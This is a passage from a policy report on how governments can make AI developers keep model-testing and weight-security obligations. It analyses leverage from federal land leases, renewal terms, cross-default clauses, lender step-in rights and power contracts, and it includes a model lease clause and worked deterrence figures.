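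If the developer plans no further site, this restraint disappears. Thomas and Worrall point out that in a known final period the host government would certainly expropriate, and that the company, knowing this, would not invest. The same reasoning can undermine an earlier deal. If both sides know that a second campus will be the developer's last, the government expects the developer to break its promises there once it has all its licenses, so it may refuse to grant the site. The developer then has no second campus to lose by breaking its promises at the first.

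A threat to end all dealings may also not be credible, because both sides would often gain from starting again after a breach. The government, for example, may still want the jobs and tax revenue from another campus. Thomas and Worrall allow for this in another version of their model. In one example, the host must then value next period's dollar at about 71 cents or more, up from 50 cents, for investment to reach its efficient level.

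Carrying out a threat to withdraw a benefit removes the leverage that the threat provided. Thomas and Worrall describe how the United States suspended aid to Sri Lanka in 1963 because the country had nationalized the oil distribution facilities of three American companies. Sri Lanka then nationalized nearly all the other petroleum marketing facilities, since it had no more aid to lose.

### Where the estimate can go wrong

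The chance of detection, p, is the hardest figure to estimate, and the developer's behavior depends on its own estimate. A government can instead calculate the minimum p needed to deter a breach. In the example, with q at 0.5, p must be at least 0.36 after signing and 0.53 after year 2. After year 4, even certain detection would produce an expected loss of only $375 million, so better monitoring alone could not deter a breach.

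Each obligation needs its own p, because a refusal to admit outside testers is much easier to notice than a careless test. If p could plausibly be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.8, planning for 0.3 is safer. The expected loss just after signing would then be $338 million, and the obligation would fail from the start.

Reputation adds to the government's leverage, because customers, staff and other governments may turn away from a developer that broke its word, even if the government never acts. This loss therefore does not depend on q. If R is the loss in dollars, and every breach that the government detects becomes public, the condition for compliance becomes p × (q × L + R) ≥ C. R would have to be at least $292 million for the developer to comply after year 4, and at least $667 million after year 6. Cable companies' behavior suggests that such losses can matter, but R is close to zero if the government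 keeps breaches confidential or if outsiders care little about the obligation.

A developer may also want some of the safety measures for its own benefit. Protecting a trained model against theft preserves an expensive asset, whereas waiting for outside tests may mostly delay sales. C should therefore include only the cost of measures beyond those the developer would have taken anyway. If half of the $400 million paid for protection the developer wanted, C would be $200 million and the obligation would hold until year 6. Officials should make this adjustment carefully, because a company may care less about harm to other people than about its own property, and it may stop at a level of protection well below the one the government needs.

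Competition can push C the other way. A developer whose model would earn $5 billion a year in profit loses a little over $400 million for each month of delay. Without a close rival, the developer may recover some of that later, because customers wait. If a competitor is about to release a similar model, customers may leave for good, and investors may conclude that the developer has fallen behind. The gain from skipping a test could then rise suddenly, and the developer would probably know this before the government did.

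Similarly, in Thomas and Worrall's model, the host government's temptation is greatest when output is unusually high, so the company has to promise it more in the future. A government that sets its release schedule using the developer's gain from breach in a quiet year will therefore hold back too little for a race. If C rose to $700 million in the example, the obligation would fail immediately after signing. To prevent that, the government would have to hold back at least $2,333 million of the $3,000 million for as long as the race lasted.

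## Writing the obligation so that it binds the right party and can be updated

Even when a government holds back enough benefits to deter a breach, the obligation can be weak because the company that signed may not control the models, or the tests it promised may be out of date. The fullest American draft of safety terms for AI data centers is Executive Order 14141, *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (January 2025). In it, President Biden told the Departments of Defense and Energy to find federal sites for large AI data centers and lease them to private companies.

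### The safety terms of Executive Order 14141

Section 4(h) listed ten terms that the departments were to write into leases or contracts, as far as their legal powers allowed. One required companies to follow technical standards for cyber, supply-chain and physical security, which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and its AI Safety Institute were to choose. The standards covered buildings, equipment and model weights, the numbers that determine how a trained model responds.

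Another term required companies that owned or operated the data centers to sign a memorandum with the AI Safety Institute on research and evaluations. The memorandum covered models that anyone developed, ran or stored at the site. Companies also had to work with the government on recurring assessments of the models' implications for national security, and to report who was investing in the project.

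These terms required little despite their broad scope. Section 4 set no deadline for an evaluation and gave nobody the power to delay a release after a bad result. The recurring assessments applied only to models developed on federal sites, so a company could have avoided them by training a model on private land and running it on federal land.

The only penalties in Section 4 were in 4(i), which required the Defense Department to issue rules within a year to protect the computing hardware on its sites. The rules had to include "appropriate penalties", and the department had to review them at least once a year. The Energy Department had to impose much the same requirements where the law allowed. Section 4 set no penalty for refusing an evaluation or leaving model weights poorly protected.

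The departments could have written their own remedies into each lease, such as a right to terminate. Without those remedies, the government would have had to rely mostly on an ordinary claim for breach of contract, and it would have struggled to show a court what a skipped test had cost it.

Applicants for a site also had to describe the AI training they planned and propose security measures. Such promises are safest if the lease repeats them, since cable companies broke some of the promises that won them their franchises.

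### Why a signed lease would have outlasted the order

President Trump revoked the order on July 23, 2025, through Executive Order 14318, *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025). The new order also makes federal land available for data centers but contains no AI safety terms. It revokes the old order in one sentence and does not mention existing leases.

It is unclear whether any leases were signed before the revocation. Under the original timetable, the departments had until June 30, 2025, to choose the winning companies, which could then apply for leases. A department that used all of that time would have had 23 days to sign a lease before the revocation.

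A lease signed in those weeks would have remained in force, because neither party can rewrite a lease alone unless its terms allow that. An executive order, by contrast, is an instruction from a president to federal agencies, and the next president can withdraw it. Order 14318 also states that it creates no rights enforceable against the government.

Changing the law does not necessarily free the government from a contract either. Two oil companies paid the government $156 million for leases off North Carolina, and Congress later passed a law that held up their exploration plans. Congress could change the law, but the Supreme Court decided in *Mobil Oil v. United States* (2000) that the government had broken the leases and had to return the money.

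That decision protects a company in the position of Vernon's investor. It does less to preserve a safety obligation, because the government holds the right to enforce it. The administration that revoked Order 14141 could also have agreed with a developer to drop the safety terms from its lease, and the developer would have had little reason to refuse. A lease can make this harder by requiring public notice before any waiver, or by giving a second public body, such as a state, its own right to enforce the terms.

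The U.S. Department of Energy's *Request for Proposal No. DE-ORR-0037830* (2025), issued later under the new order, offers developers about 245 acres at Oak Ridge, Tennessee. Its general lease requirements and list of possible mandatory clauses include no duty to test models or protect their weights, although the department reserves the right to add requirements.

The same document is much stricter about foreign influence. The department can review the project for the life of the lease, require a company to leave the project, and terminate the lease if a serious risk cannot be reduced enough. The leaseholder cannot appeal the outcome of a review and must report relevant changes within 15 business days. Officials therefore already have a template for a duty that continues after construction, and they could use it for model security.

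They still have opportunities to do so. World Nuclear News' *Amentum selected for Savannah River AI project* (2026) reports that part of the Energy Department chose the contractor Amentum in July 2026 to negotiate a phased lease for a data center in South Carolina. RAND's *AI Data Center Siting on Federal Lands* recommends formal guidelines for such partnerships, covering security responsibilities among other subjects.

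### The leaseholder may not control the models

At the Portsmouth campus in Ohio, several companies stand between the government and the models. The Energy Department owns the former enrichment plant site and in November 2025 proposed leasing out 189 acres there, according to its short environmental notice, *CX-270875* (2025). SB Energy will build, own and operate the data centers.

OpenAI was only the intended tenant until August 2026, when it agreed to a 20-year lease with SB Energy. Kirkland & Ellis' *Kirkland Advises SB Energy on 20-Year Lease with OpenAI* (2026) puts OpenAI's share at 8 gigawatts of computing capacity. The Energy Mag's *NVIDIA, SB Energy Partner for 8 GW AI Data Center Campus* reports that the tenant will formally be an affiliate of OpenAI.

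| Party | Role at Portsmouth | What a safety obligation would need from it |
|---|---|---|
| Energy Department | Owns the federal land | Refusal of unsuitable tenants; enforcement of the lease |
| SB Energy | Builds, owns and operates the data centers | Physical security; access for inspectors; power to suspend a tenant |
| OpenAI's affiliate | Tenant | Control over who can use the computers |
| OpenAI | Develops the models | Access to the models; decisions about testing and release |
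| Nvidia | Exclusive supplier of the AI computing equipment; investor in SB Energy | Hardware security |

Order 14141 would have fitted this arrangement badly. It placed most of its duties on "non-Federal parties", defined as companies that had a contract with one of the two departments. SB Energy would have qualified as a leaseholder, but OpenAI would not have unless it had signed a contract too. SB Energy could then have owed the AI Safety Institute a memorandum about models it had no right to show anyone. Section 4(h) expressly allowed owners and operators to differ, but only one of the ten terms was addressed to "AI developers", and it was about buying American-made chips.

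The land is also split between federal and private ownership. SB Energy's permit applications identify just over 1,000 acres of private land for data centers and power plants. *OpenAI announces plans to lease much of a proposed data center campus* (Forster, 2026) reported that it was unclear whether OpenAI's first buildings would be on the federal site. A duty that applied only to "the leased land" might cover none of those buildings.

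The agreement could instead cover the whole campus, or every model the developer makes, wherever it runs. Covering every model stops the developer from avoiding the duty by moving work to another campus. It also makes complying more expensive, so the government needs more leverage.

To cover the several parties involved, Pike County (2026) published a draft term sheet in November that defines "the Company" as SB Energy together with its affiliates, tenants, operators and successors. The draft deals mainly with taxes and payments to the community, and the parties have not yet agreed to it. The definition could make SB Energy responsible for what its tenant, OpenAI, does. But a contract generally cannot bind a company that has not agreed to it, so the county would still need OpenAI's signature to enforce a promise against OpenAI directly.

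### Terms that reach the developer

The simplest solution is for the developer to sign an agreement with the government before moving in. A landowner can insist on this if the lease requires its consent to new tenants. At Oak Ridge, the leaseholder needs written approval for any transfer or sublease, and the department can withhold it for "any justifiable reason". The department consents to each tenant only once, so it has to obtain the signature before it approves the sublease.

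The lease can also require the leaseholder to pass the duty on to its tenants. Oak Ridge's draft clause against kickbacks must go into every subcontract, and subcontractors must pass it on in turn. A safety version should let the government enforce the duty directly against the tenant. Otherwise enforcement would depend on the landlord, and SB Energy would be reluctant to act against OpenAI, which is taking most of its campus and is also one of its investors.

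A requirement for consent to transfers doesn't cover a sale of the tenant itself, because the lease doesn't change hands. The lease therefore needs to treat a change of control of the tenant as a transfer. Oak Ridge's possible clauses would partly address this by requiring advance notice of new directors and certain foreign investments.

A tenant that is only an affiliate may own few assets and no models. A parent guarantee makes the parent company answerable for the affiliate's duties, but only for those its wording covers. Nvidia is guaranteeing part of the Portsmouth project, for example, and its *Securing the Infrastructure of Intelligence* explains that this support is limited to defined portions of the lease and power payments and a commitment on the site's residual value. A safety guarantee would have to commit OpenAI itself to carry out the testing and security duties, as well as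 to pay if its affiliate did not.

Cross-default makes a breach of one agreement count as a breach of another, so a developer has more to lose. In the earlier $3 billion example, the government needed at least $1,333 million of leverage. Suppose losing a land lease would cost the developer $800 million, and losing both the lease and a public power contract would cost it $1,500 million. The threat of losing the lease alone would not deter a breach, but the threat of losing both agreements through cross-default would.

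Cross-default can punish the wrong company. SB Energy could lose its land because OpenAI skipped a test, and lenders would hesitate to finance buildings exposed to that risk. The lease can reduce the risk by letting SB Energy keep the land if it promptly suspends the tenant that broke the rules. Cross-default also gives officials a larger threat that they could misuse, so it should apply only to serious breaches of listed duties.

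The Oak Ridge document mentions cross-default for a different purpose. It bars the leaseholder from linking the lease to its other debts without approval, which helps prevent a missed loan payment from endangering the project.

### Fixed standards, amended standards and reopener clauses

A lease can require the developer to follow a named standard as it stands at signing. Both sides then know what the duty will cost, and the government cannot use the duty to demand more once the data center is built. But the duty weakens as the standard's tests become outdated.

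An obligation to meet a standard "as amended" changes when the standard does, but the wording has to specify which future changes it covers. Oak Ridge's terms require construction and other development work to follow laws "as they may be amended from time to time". A separate term, covering all uses of the property, requires compliance with applicable laws but omits those words. In a dispute over a new rule for operating data centers, a leaseholder could argue that the omission was deliberate. The leases in *Mobil Oil* subjected the companies to some future regulations, but the Supreme Court held that this did not extend to the new law in that case.

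Amendments can also weaken a standard, and the body responsible for it may not last. The Commerce Department renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025, less than five months after Order 14141 gave it several tasks. A lease should therefore name a successor to that body and state what happens if there is none.

A reopener clause lets specified obligations be revised during the life of the agreement. Federal hydropower licenses are a useful precedent because they can last up to 50 years. Under the Federal Power Act, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission and the license holder can change a license only by mutual agreement and after 30 days' public notice. The Commission avoids this restriction by reserving powers in the license itself.

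A standard article in federal hydropower licenses lets the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission order reasonable changes to a dam's structures and operation to protect fish and wildlife. The commission can act on its own initiative or on the recommendation of the Interior Secretary or state wildlife agencies, after notice and an opportunity for a hearing. An AI lease could similarly fix its purpose as preventing the theft of model weights but let officials revise the security measures.

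The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has broad power over operating reactors, but its backfit rule limits when it can use new requirements to force changes to an existing plant. The commission must normally show that a change would substantially increase protection and that the benefit justifies the cost. It does not have to show this if the change is needed for adequate protection of the public or to bring the plant into compliance with existing requirements.

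An AI lease needs a power to revise its tests, so that an obsolete one does not last for decades. It also needs a limit on that power, so that whoever holds it cannot use it to extract concessions once the other party has invested.

The nuclear test would need some adjustment for AI. Engineers can estimate from long experience how a new valve or pump changes the risk of an accident, but nobody can estimate as confidently how much a new model evaluation reduces the risk of serious harm. If officials had to prove a measurable benefit for each revision, the developer could block most of them. A more workable test would be whether the existing measure still serves its stated purpose, and whether the replacement would do so better at a reasonable cost.

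### A model clause

The clause below is for a lease of public land. "Agency" means the public landowner, and "Leaseholder" means the company that leases the land. An attached schedule would list each safety duty, its purpose and the models it covers.

| Clause | Reason for the wording |
|---|---|
| 1. "Developer" means any company that trains, stores or runs a covered model on the Campus. "Campus" means the leased land and any adjoining land the Leaseholder uses for the same project. | The duty follows control of the models, whoever owns the buildings or chips. It also covers private land like that at Portsmouth. |
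| 2. No Developer may use the Campus until it and its ultimate parent have signed the Schedule with the Agency. The parent guarantees performance as well as payment. | The Agency gets a direct claim against the company that decides on testing and release, and obtains it before giving consent. |
| 3. The Leaseholder shall include this clause in every sublease and operating contract, require others to do the same, and keep the right to suspend a Developer that breaches the Schedule. | The duty passes down the chain, and the landlord has the power to act on it. |
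| 4. No sublease, transfer or change of control takes effect without the Agency's written consent. Any new Developer and its parent must first sign the Schedule. | Selling the tenant company cannot remove the obligation. |
| 5. A Developer shall follow the standards named in the Schedule, as their issuing body or its successor amends them. A weaker amendment does not apply unless the Agency adopts it under line 9. If no body maintains a standard, its last version applies. | The standard can improve automatically, but it does not weaken or disappear automatically. |
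| 6. Every two years, or after a serious incident, the Agency may propose replacing a measure that no longer serves its stated purpose. If the parties do not agree within 60 days, an independent expert shall decide whether the replacement serves that purpose better at reasonable cost. The old measure applies until then. No revision may add a new purpose. | This is the reopener. Its limits are adapted from the backfit rule, and its 60 days from the Nevada coal contract. Officials cannot use it to demand jobs or higher rent. |
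| 7. If the Agency finds an immediate danger to life or national security, a revision within the stated purposes applies at once. The expert shall review it within 30 days. | An emergency should not have to wait for a cost dispute. The later review discourages false alarms. |
| 8. A serious breach that a Developer does not correct within 30 days is a breach of this lease and of each agreement in the Annex. The Leaseholder keeps its rights if it suspends the Developer within 10 days after that. | This is the cross-default, with a way for an innocent landlord to keep its land. The linked agreements need a matching term. |
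| 9. The Agency may waive or weaken a duty only in writing, with reasons, after 30 days' public notice. | A later administration can still give up the obligation, but it has to do so openly. |

Lawyers would have to adapt this to the agency's powers. For example, an agency that cannot legally accept an outside expert's decision could make the expert's role advisory.

The first line would also be hard to negotiate at a place like Portsmouth, because SB Energy could give up the federal acres and build only on private land. The Energy Department can therefore extend the duty to the whole campus only if its land, or something else it offers with the lease, is worth more to the project than avoiding the duty.

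## Lease length, revocation and renewal on public land

Public land helps to enforce an AI safety condition only while the government can take the land back or refuse the developer more of it, and the developer would mind. Much depends on the legal form of the grant and on one or two powers that officials can give up when they make it.

### What the government keeps under each form

A buyer of public land gets title, and the government keeps only the conditions it wrote into the deed. A leaseholder has to give the land back eventually. A right of way, or easement, only lets someone run a road, pipe or cable across land that the government still owns and uses.

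The U.S. Army also grants licenses, but its regulation *Management of Title and Granting Use of Real Property* (2024) warns that the different forms of grant are not interchangeable. The Army can end a license with minimal notice, so the regulation advises against using one for a significant investment. A license would give officials great power over a data center, but no sensible company would build there on those terms.

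Suppose a developer builds on private land beside a military base and needs a right of way for a gas pipe or power line across the base. The military department can set the terms it considers advisable, which could include a safety obligation. Section 2668 of title 10 of the U.S. Code lets the department end the easement if the holder breaks those terms, stops using it for two years or abandons it. The department's leverage would depend on what it would cost the developer to reroute the line, including any revenue lost in the meantime.

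| Form | What the government keeps | What the developer could lose after a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Sale | Conditions in the deed | Usually nothing connected with the land |
| Long lease | Title, rent, and any right to terminate that the lease contains | The site, if the lease makes the breach a ground for termination; otherwise a distant renewal |
| Short lease with renewals | The same, plus a decision at each renewal | The site, at the next renewal |
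| Right of way | Title, and on military land a statutory power to end the grant for breach | The road, pipe or line, and whatever depends on it |

### The five-year limit and the power to revoke

The armed forces lease land under 10 U.S.C. 2667, which covers property that a department does not currently need but does not intend to dispose of. An enhanced use lease allows private development of such land in return for rent or services.

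By default, a lease under section 2667 may last no more than five years and must let the secretary of the department revoke it at any time. These rules favor the government, but the secretary can waive either one by finding that doing so would promote the national defense or be in the public interest.

The same law lets the secretary choose lease terms on those grounds, so the secretary could plausibly require the lessee to protect model weights. The lessee must pay at least the lease's fair market value, in cash or in kind. A safety obligation makes a lease less attractive to bidders and so may reduce its market rent, in which case the government bears the cost of the obligation.

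Lenders have good reason to want both default rules set aside. Suppose a bank lends money for a $10 billion data center, to be repaid over 15 years. Under the default rules, the lease would end ten years before the final payment, and an official could revoke it sooner. Once the developer had sunk $6 billion into the project, as in the earlier example, it would be as exposed as Vernon's mine owner.

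Giving up the power to revoke removes that danger but can create the opposite one. The government gives up a threat that would be worth up to $6 billion against the finished site before the developer has run any tests. Unless the lease puts something in its place, the government loses most of its leverage at signing rather than gradually over the life of the lease.

A secretary who gives up the power to revoke a lease at any time can replace it with a right to terminate for listed, serious breaches. Lenders already finance buildings on leased land that the landlord can take back for unpaid rent, so the principle is familiar to them. The secretary's written finding could also state that omitting the general power is in the public interest because the lease contains this narrower right. A later official who wanted to drop the safety terms would then have to explain why the finding still held.

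Officials should not rely on emergency powers to enforce safety conditions, because a skipped model evaluation would rarely coincide with a national emergency. According to *32 C.F.R. Subpart C*, the Army can revoke a lease during a national emergency even if the lease omits the usual revocation clause. Section 2667 itself contains no such rule, so the lease should state whether the Army has this power.

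### What the Army, Air Force and Energy Department are offering

The Army has recently halved the lease term it offers. In January 2026 it sought data center developers for Fort Hood, Fort Bragg, Fort Bliss and Dugway Proving Ground. In its notice, *Enhanced use lease for commercial data centers* (2026), it proposed 50-year leases and allowed bidders to suggest a renewal option. It proposed the same term in a later request for power plants, and ExecutiveGov also describes those leases as typically starting at 50 years.

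In November 2026 the Army requested proposals for nine installations with an initial term of 25 years (National Law Review, 2026). Developers may propose renewals but must justify their length. The sites again include Fort Bragg and Fort Hood, along with several depots (EconoTimes, *Army Opens Nine Sites to Power and Data Center Proposals*, 2026). This time the Army mainly wants power plants, and it will consider a data center only as part of a project that includes a power plant.

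Congress may have influenced the choice of 25 years by ordering guidance in 2022 on when a longer lease under section 2667 is in the public interest. A 25-year lease still needs a finding that overrides the five-year limit.

Following the January request, the Army provisionally chose the investment firm Carlyle for about 1,384 acres at Fort Bliss, Texas, and the data center company CyrusOne for about 1,201 acres at Dugway, Utah. The Army's announcement, *Army reaches conditional agreement with private industry for hyperscaled data centers* (2026), describes the deal as "not yet final", with exclusive negotiations to follow. Bloomberg Government's *Army Taps Private Capital to Build Data Centers on Its Bases* (2026) reports that the leases are to run for 50 years. Two months later, a congresswoman's letter about local objections, *Rep. Escobar Letter to SECARMY on Fort Bliss Data Center* (2026),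 still called the Fort Bliss lease "proposed".

The Army had the most leverage before it chose. It had warned bidders in January that it would not negotiate the substantive lease terms further, so a company that disliked a safety obligation would have had to leave the site to a rival. Once the Army was dealing with one company for each site, it began moving toward the dependence on a winning bidder that Williamson described. Neither Carlyle nor CyrusOne is known for developing AI models, either, so the Army would need the kind of terms that Portsmouth needs to cover a tenant that does.

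In October 2025, the U.S. Air Force offered parcels at five bases and required projects of at least $500 million and more than 100 megawatts. Edwards Air Force Base's *Have questions about the solicitation for AI data centers* lists a proposed 50-year term for the base's California site. In April 2026, the Air Force offered about 4,700 more acres at three installations in Alaska (Jamison, 2026, *Air Force Seeks Industry Partners for AI Data Center Development in Alaska*).

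Developers do not always want this land. Miller's *Notification of AI Data Center No Proposal* reported that none of the potential bidders planned to submit a proposal for Arnold Air Force Base in Tennessee. National Law Review attributes the mixed results of the 2025 offers to federal leasing restrictions, environmental reviews and base security, when comparable private sites were available. It also argues that local opposition to data centers elsewhere may now make bases more attractive. As at Portsmouth, a safety obligation on public land could lead the developer to choose a private site instead.

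Energy Department sites fall under different laws. *Legal and Regulatory Considerations for Data Center Development on Federal Land* (Doran, Morton and colleagues, 2026) traces the department's power to sell or lease them to the Atomic Energy Act and the Department of Energy Organization Act. So the five-year limit and the revocation rule in section 2667 do not apply. Officials have to check what the department's own statutes allow and write any right to terminate into the lease.

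The Department of Energy has sought developers for sites in Idaho, Tennessee, South Carolina and Kentucky. According to Perkins Coie's *Department Of Energy Solicits Proposals For AI Data Centers And Co-located Power* (2025), the department offers the sites "as is, where is" and makes the developer responsible for building, operating and dismantling the project.

Section 2667 does not cover land managed by the Bureau of Land Management either. TechRadar's *The US wants to fill thousands of acres of public land* reports 35 data center-related applications on that land, 17 of them for whole campuses.

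### No known lease contains a duty about AI models

No signed lease of military or Energy Department land is publicly known to contain a duty about AI models. The public notices cover rent, electricity, restoring the land and, in some cases, foreign ownership. In January the Army said its objective was to maximize its financial return. Its detailed terms are in a sample lease attached to the notice, and the final leases could add others, so a safety duty could still be included.

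Some existing terms would help enforce a safety condition. Doran and colleagues note that Army leases give the agency inspection rights, and an Army regulation requires garrison commanders to review every lease with the tenant each year. Inspectors could check locks, visitor records and network equipment during that review. They would need different skills and access to the developer's records to tell whether the developer had tested a model properly.

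The January notice also makes leaseholders responsible for following applicable laws "as they may be amended from time to time". This wording covers operation as well as construction, so it is broader than the similar term at Oak Ridge. If Congress later required data center operators to secure model weights, breaking that law could also be a breach of the lease. A law that applied only to AI developers might not have this effect, because the leaseholder may not be one.

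### Why a distant renewal deters so little

Suppose that leaving a running site would cost the developer $6 billion and, generously, that this cost never falls. As in the earlier example, the developer gains $400 million from a breach, there is a 30 percent chance that the government detects the breach and acts, and the discount rate is 10 percent.

| When the government can take the site back | Loss in today's value | Expected loss from breach | Does complying pay? |
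|---|---|---|---|
| As soon as it establishes a serious breach | $6,000m | $1,800m | Yes |
| At a renewal in 5 years | $3,726m | $1,118m | Yes |
| At a renewal in 15 years | $1,436m | $431m | Barely |
| At a renewal in 25 years | $554m | $166m | No |
| At a renewal in 50 years | $51m | $15m | No |

If the only sanction is refusing to renew, a 25-year lease therefore does almost nothing to enforce an obligation that matters in the next three years. Even at the end of those three years, the expected loss would be just $221 million. These figures also overstate the deterrent effect of distant renewals. After 25 years the buildings will be old, and the developer may want to leave regardless. Officials would also have to punish a breach from two decades earlier, perhaps by a company that had since changed hands.

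The Army's move from 50-year to 25-year leases therefore matters less than it seems. Both terms are too long for the risk of non-renewal to deter an early breach, and a right to terminate for breach would work under either. A longer lease can make that right a stronger deterrent, because the developer has more years of profit to lose.

Requiring renewal every five years gives officials leverage over the developer, but lenders will again fear hold-up if officials can refuse for any reason. The lease can prevent this by giving the developer a right to renew unless it has committed a serious breach and failed to correct it. The bank's risk then depends on the borrower's conduct rather than on the next secretary's preferences.

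Such a renewal has one advantage over a right to terminate. To terminate a lease, officials have to start a dispute, which they can avoid by doing nothing. If the lease instead expires unless an independent assessor has certified compliance, their inaction hurts the developer. Still, as with the cable franchises, a renewal date alone doesn't guarantee that anyone will examine the record closely.

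### Matching land to building phases

A developer does not need all its land on the first day. The Army's January request called for plans to supply enough power for a fully built data center within five years of signing, according to Strategic Partnerships, a consultancy. The Air Force and the Energy Department accept phased projects. A lease could release land in phases too, with the first parcel available at signing and others in, say, years two and four.

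At each release date, the developer would have to show that it had met its safety obligations so far. This timing suits an obligation that matters in the next three years, because the government would still hold land the developer needed soon. But by year five it would have released all the land. The first five-year renewal should fall no later than the last release, so that the government can refuse renewal once it has no land left to withhold.

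If the first parcel is large enough for the entire campus, the developer will have little need for the later ones. If it is too small, the developer will be exposed to hold-up once it has built there, because it will have paid for roads and power connections that make sense only for a larger site. A fair compromise is a first parcel just large enough to operate profitably by itself.

An option on adjoining land works in a similar way after construction. The developer gets the right to lease the next parcel at an agreed rent, provided it has met its obligations. Savannah River has room for this, since Perkins Coie reports that the Energy Department expects to lease 250 to 450 of the more than 3,100 acres that developers could use there.

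Officials should find it easier to withhold an option than to close a working campus, because nobody loses a job, no customer loses service, and the lenders for the first phase keep their security. Suppose this raised the chance that the government would act on a detected breach from 50 percent to 90 percent. The option would then need to be worth about $741 million to the developer to deter the $400 million breach. At 50 percent, the developer would need to stand to lose $1,333 million.

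An option on empty land is worth little to a developer that can expand elsewhere or has stopped growing. It is worth more if the parcel has something scarce, especially electricity. RAND compared 31 possible sites and found that nearly all those on military and Energy Department land lacked the generating capacity for a gigawatt-scale data center. At that scale, the energy infrastructure costs about as much as the data center. A developer that has built spare capacity on the first parcel has a strong reason to want the second, because it cannot easily move a power plant.

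### Rent that rises after a breach

Officials could charge higher rent for breaches too minor to justify eviction. Section 2667 sets a minimum rent but no maximum, so the lease could set the normal rent at market value and add a surcharge from the date of a breach until the developer corrects it.

A surcharge would have to be heavy to deter a serious breach, though. If the government had a 90 percent chance of imposing it after detecting a breach, the surcharge would again have to cost the developer about $741 million in present value, or roughly $82 million a year over a 25-year lease. By comparison, Bisnow's *Army Taps KKR And Carlyle For $4B Of Data Centers* puts the expected cost of the Fort Bliss and Dugway projects at $2 billion each. Courts may also refuse to enforce a charge they regard as a penalty. Higher rent therefore suits smaller breaches better, such as late reports or delayed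 access for inspectors, where the developer gains much less.

The kind of rent the government accepts can weaken its other means of enforcing lease conditions. At Fort Bliss and Dugway, the Army will receive a dedicated share of the computing power for weapons and decision-making systems, according to The Washington Times (2026). In November the Army said it preferred payment in kind, and it required developers to supply the base with backup power for at least 14 days after a grid failure. National Law Review describes longer periods, up to 90 days, as an advantage for bidders.

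The Army has good reason to want computing and emergency power from a data center on its land, but a commander who depends on them will be reluctant to evict the leaseholder, and the leaseholder will know it. Cash rent avoids this problem. If the Army prefers services, the lease should require the leaseholder to keep providing them throughout any dispute and until a replacement takes over.

### Protecting lenders without protecting the developer

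A right to terminate for breach will worry lenders even if the grounds are narrow, because the borrower could lose the site through conduct the lender never saw. Long leases commonly address this by requiring the landlord to notify the lender of a breach, give it extra time to correct the problem, and let it step in and replace the tenant instead of losing the lease.

These terms work best for unpaid rent, because a bank can pay rent but cannot run a model evaluation or retrieve stolen weights. The lease therefore has to define what counts as correcting a safety breach. After a skipped test, the developer might have to stop running the model at the site until outside testers have examined it. After a theft, which nobody can undo, the developer might have to close the security gap and pass an independent inspection.

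Lenders will also want more time than safety allows. Finding a new operator for a large campus could take many months, and a dangerous model should not keep running while they search. The lease can put the two decisions on different timetables:

| Time after notice of a serious breach | What happens |
|---|---|
| Immediately | The agency notifies the leaseholder and its lenders. The developer stops the activity that caused the breach. |
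| 30 days | The developer's time to correct the breach ends. |
| Next 10 days | The leaseholder suspends a developer that has not corrected it. |
| Next 6 months | If the leaseholder fails to act, lenders may take over the lease and propose a new operator, who must sign the safety schedule. |
| After that | The agency may terminate the lease. |

The first periods match those in the model clause, and the six months are only a starting point for negotiation. Lenders should have to keep the site secure and pay the rent while they control it. Otherwise they could use the extra time to wait for a friendlier administration.

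The right to step in also changes who bears the loss. If lenders provided $4 billion of the $6 billion sunk in the site and have no claim on the developer's other assets, the developer stands to lose only $2 billion, which is still more than the $1.333 billion needed to deter the breach. If they provided $5 billion, the developer would stand to lose only $1 billion, which is too little, and the government would need a guarantee from the developer's parent company or some other security.

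Officials may gain more than they lose by letting lenders replace a company that breaks its safety conditions and keep the data center running. Ending the lease outright could hurt banks, pension funds and every other tenant on the campus, all of whom would press the government to back down. If lenders can bring in a replacement, the government can remove the company without closing the site, and that threat is easier to believe than a threat to shut down a multibillion-dollar campus.

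## Grid connection, power contracts and curtailment

A data center receives its grid connection once but needs electricity every hour it runs. Control over its power could therefore be a stronger way to keep enforcing safety conditions than control over its land, because a cutoff would stop the campus's revenue at once, even if its lease had years left. But hardly anyone in the United States has legal authority to cut off power over an AI safety breach, and many developers are building their own power plants.

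### Who approves the connection and who supplies the electricity

Before a large site connects, engineers study whether the lines and power plants can handle the extra demand. Approval is granted once, and it has served its purpose when the utility has built the substation and switched the site on. But service continues every month under a contract or a tariff, which is a published list of prices and terms for all customers of the same kind.

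*FERC Directs Grid Operators to Reform Procedures for Large Loads* (Wilson and Li, 2026) describes the traditional division of authority between federal and state regulators. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) regulates interstate transmission and wholesale sales. States regulate retail sales, local distribution and utilities' obligations to serve their customers.

| Body | Role in the connection | Role once the site is running |
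|---|---|---|
| Utility | Builds the lines and signs the agreement | Delivers electricity and sends the bill |
| Grid operator, such as ERCOT in most of Texas | Studies the effect on the grid | Orders cuts in an emergency |
| State commission | Sets rules and cost shares | Approves retail prices and terms |
| FERC | Reviews grid operators' rules for transmission service | Regulates transmission and wholesale prices |
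| Federal power agency | Allocates power from federal dams | Supplies it under long-term contracts |

None of these bodies has the expertise to judge whether a developer tested a model properly. An AI agency would have to make that judgment, and it would need the power to instruct a utility or grid operator to act on it.

### The duty to serve

A utility generally has to serve any customer in its territory that pays its bills and meets the published terms. The utility is often a monopoly, so a customer it refused might have no other supplier. The utility can treat customers differently if their differences affect the service. For example, it can charge a 500-megawatt campus for new transmission lines that a bakery does not need.

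A data center draws the same electricity whether or not its models have passed their safety tests. A utility would therefore struggle to defend disconnecting a developer for skipping a test unless a law or an enforceable contract allowed it. The developer could agree to this condition in a special contract, but a regulated utility would usually need its state commission to approve the contract, and the commission would need a legal basis for doing so.

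Texas regulators have already faced a milder version of this problem. The state asked data centers about water, noise, tax incentives and ownership before connecting them. Holland & Knight's *Data Center Industry Responds In Wake Of Texas' Dynamic Regulatory Changes* (2026) reports that the regulators admitted to a legislative committee that they had no explicit authority over these matters and would rely on voluntary statements. Regulators would find it even harder to claim authority over model testing because, unlike noise and water use, it isn't an effect of the physical site.

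### What the existing terms protect

AEP Ohio, the utility investing in transmission lines for the Portsmouth campus, has special terms for data centers. The Public Utilities Commission of Ohio (PUCO, 2025) ordered these terms to protect households and other businesses from paying for unused lines if a data center closes early or never reaches its planned size.

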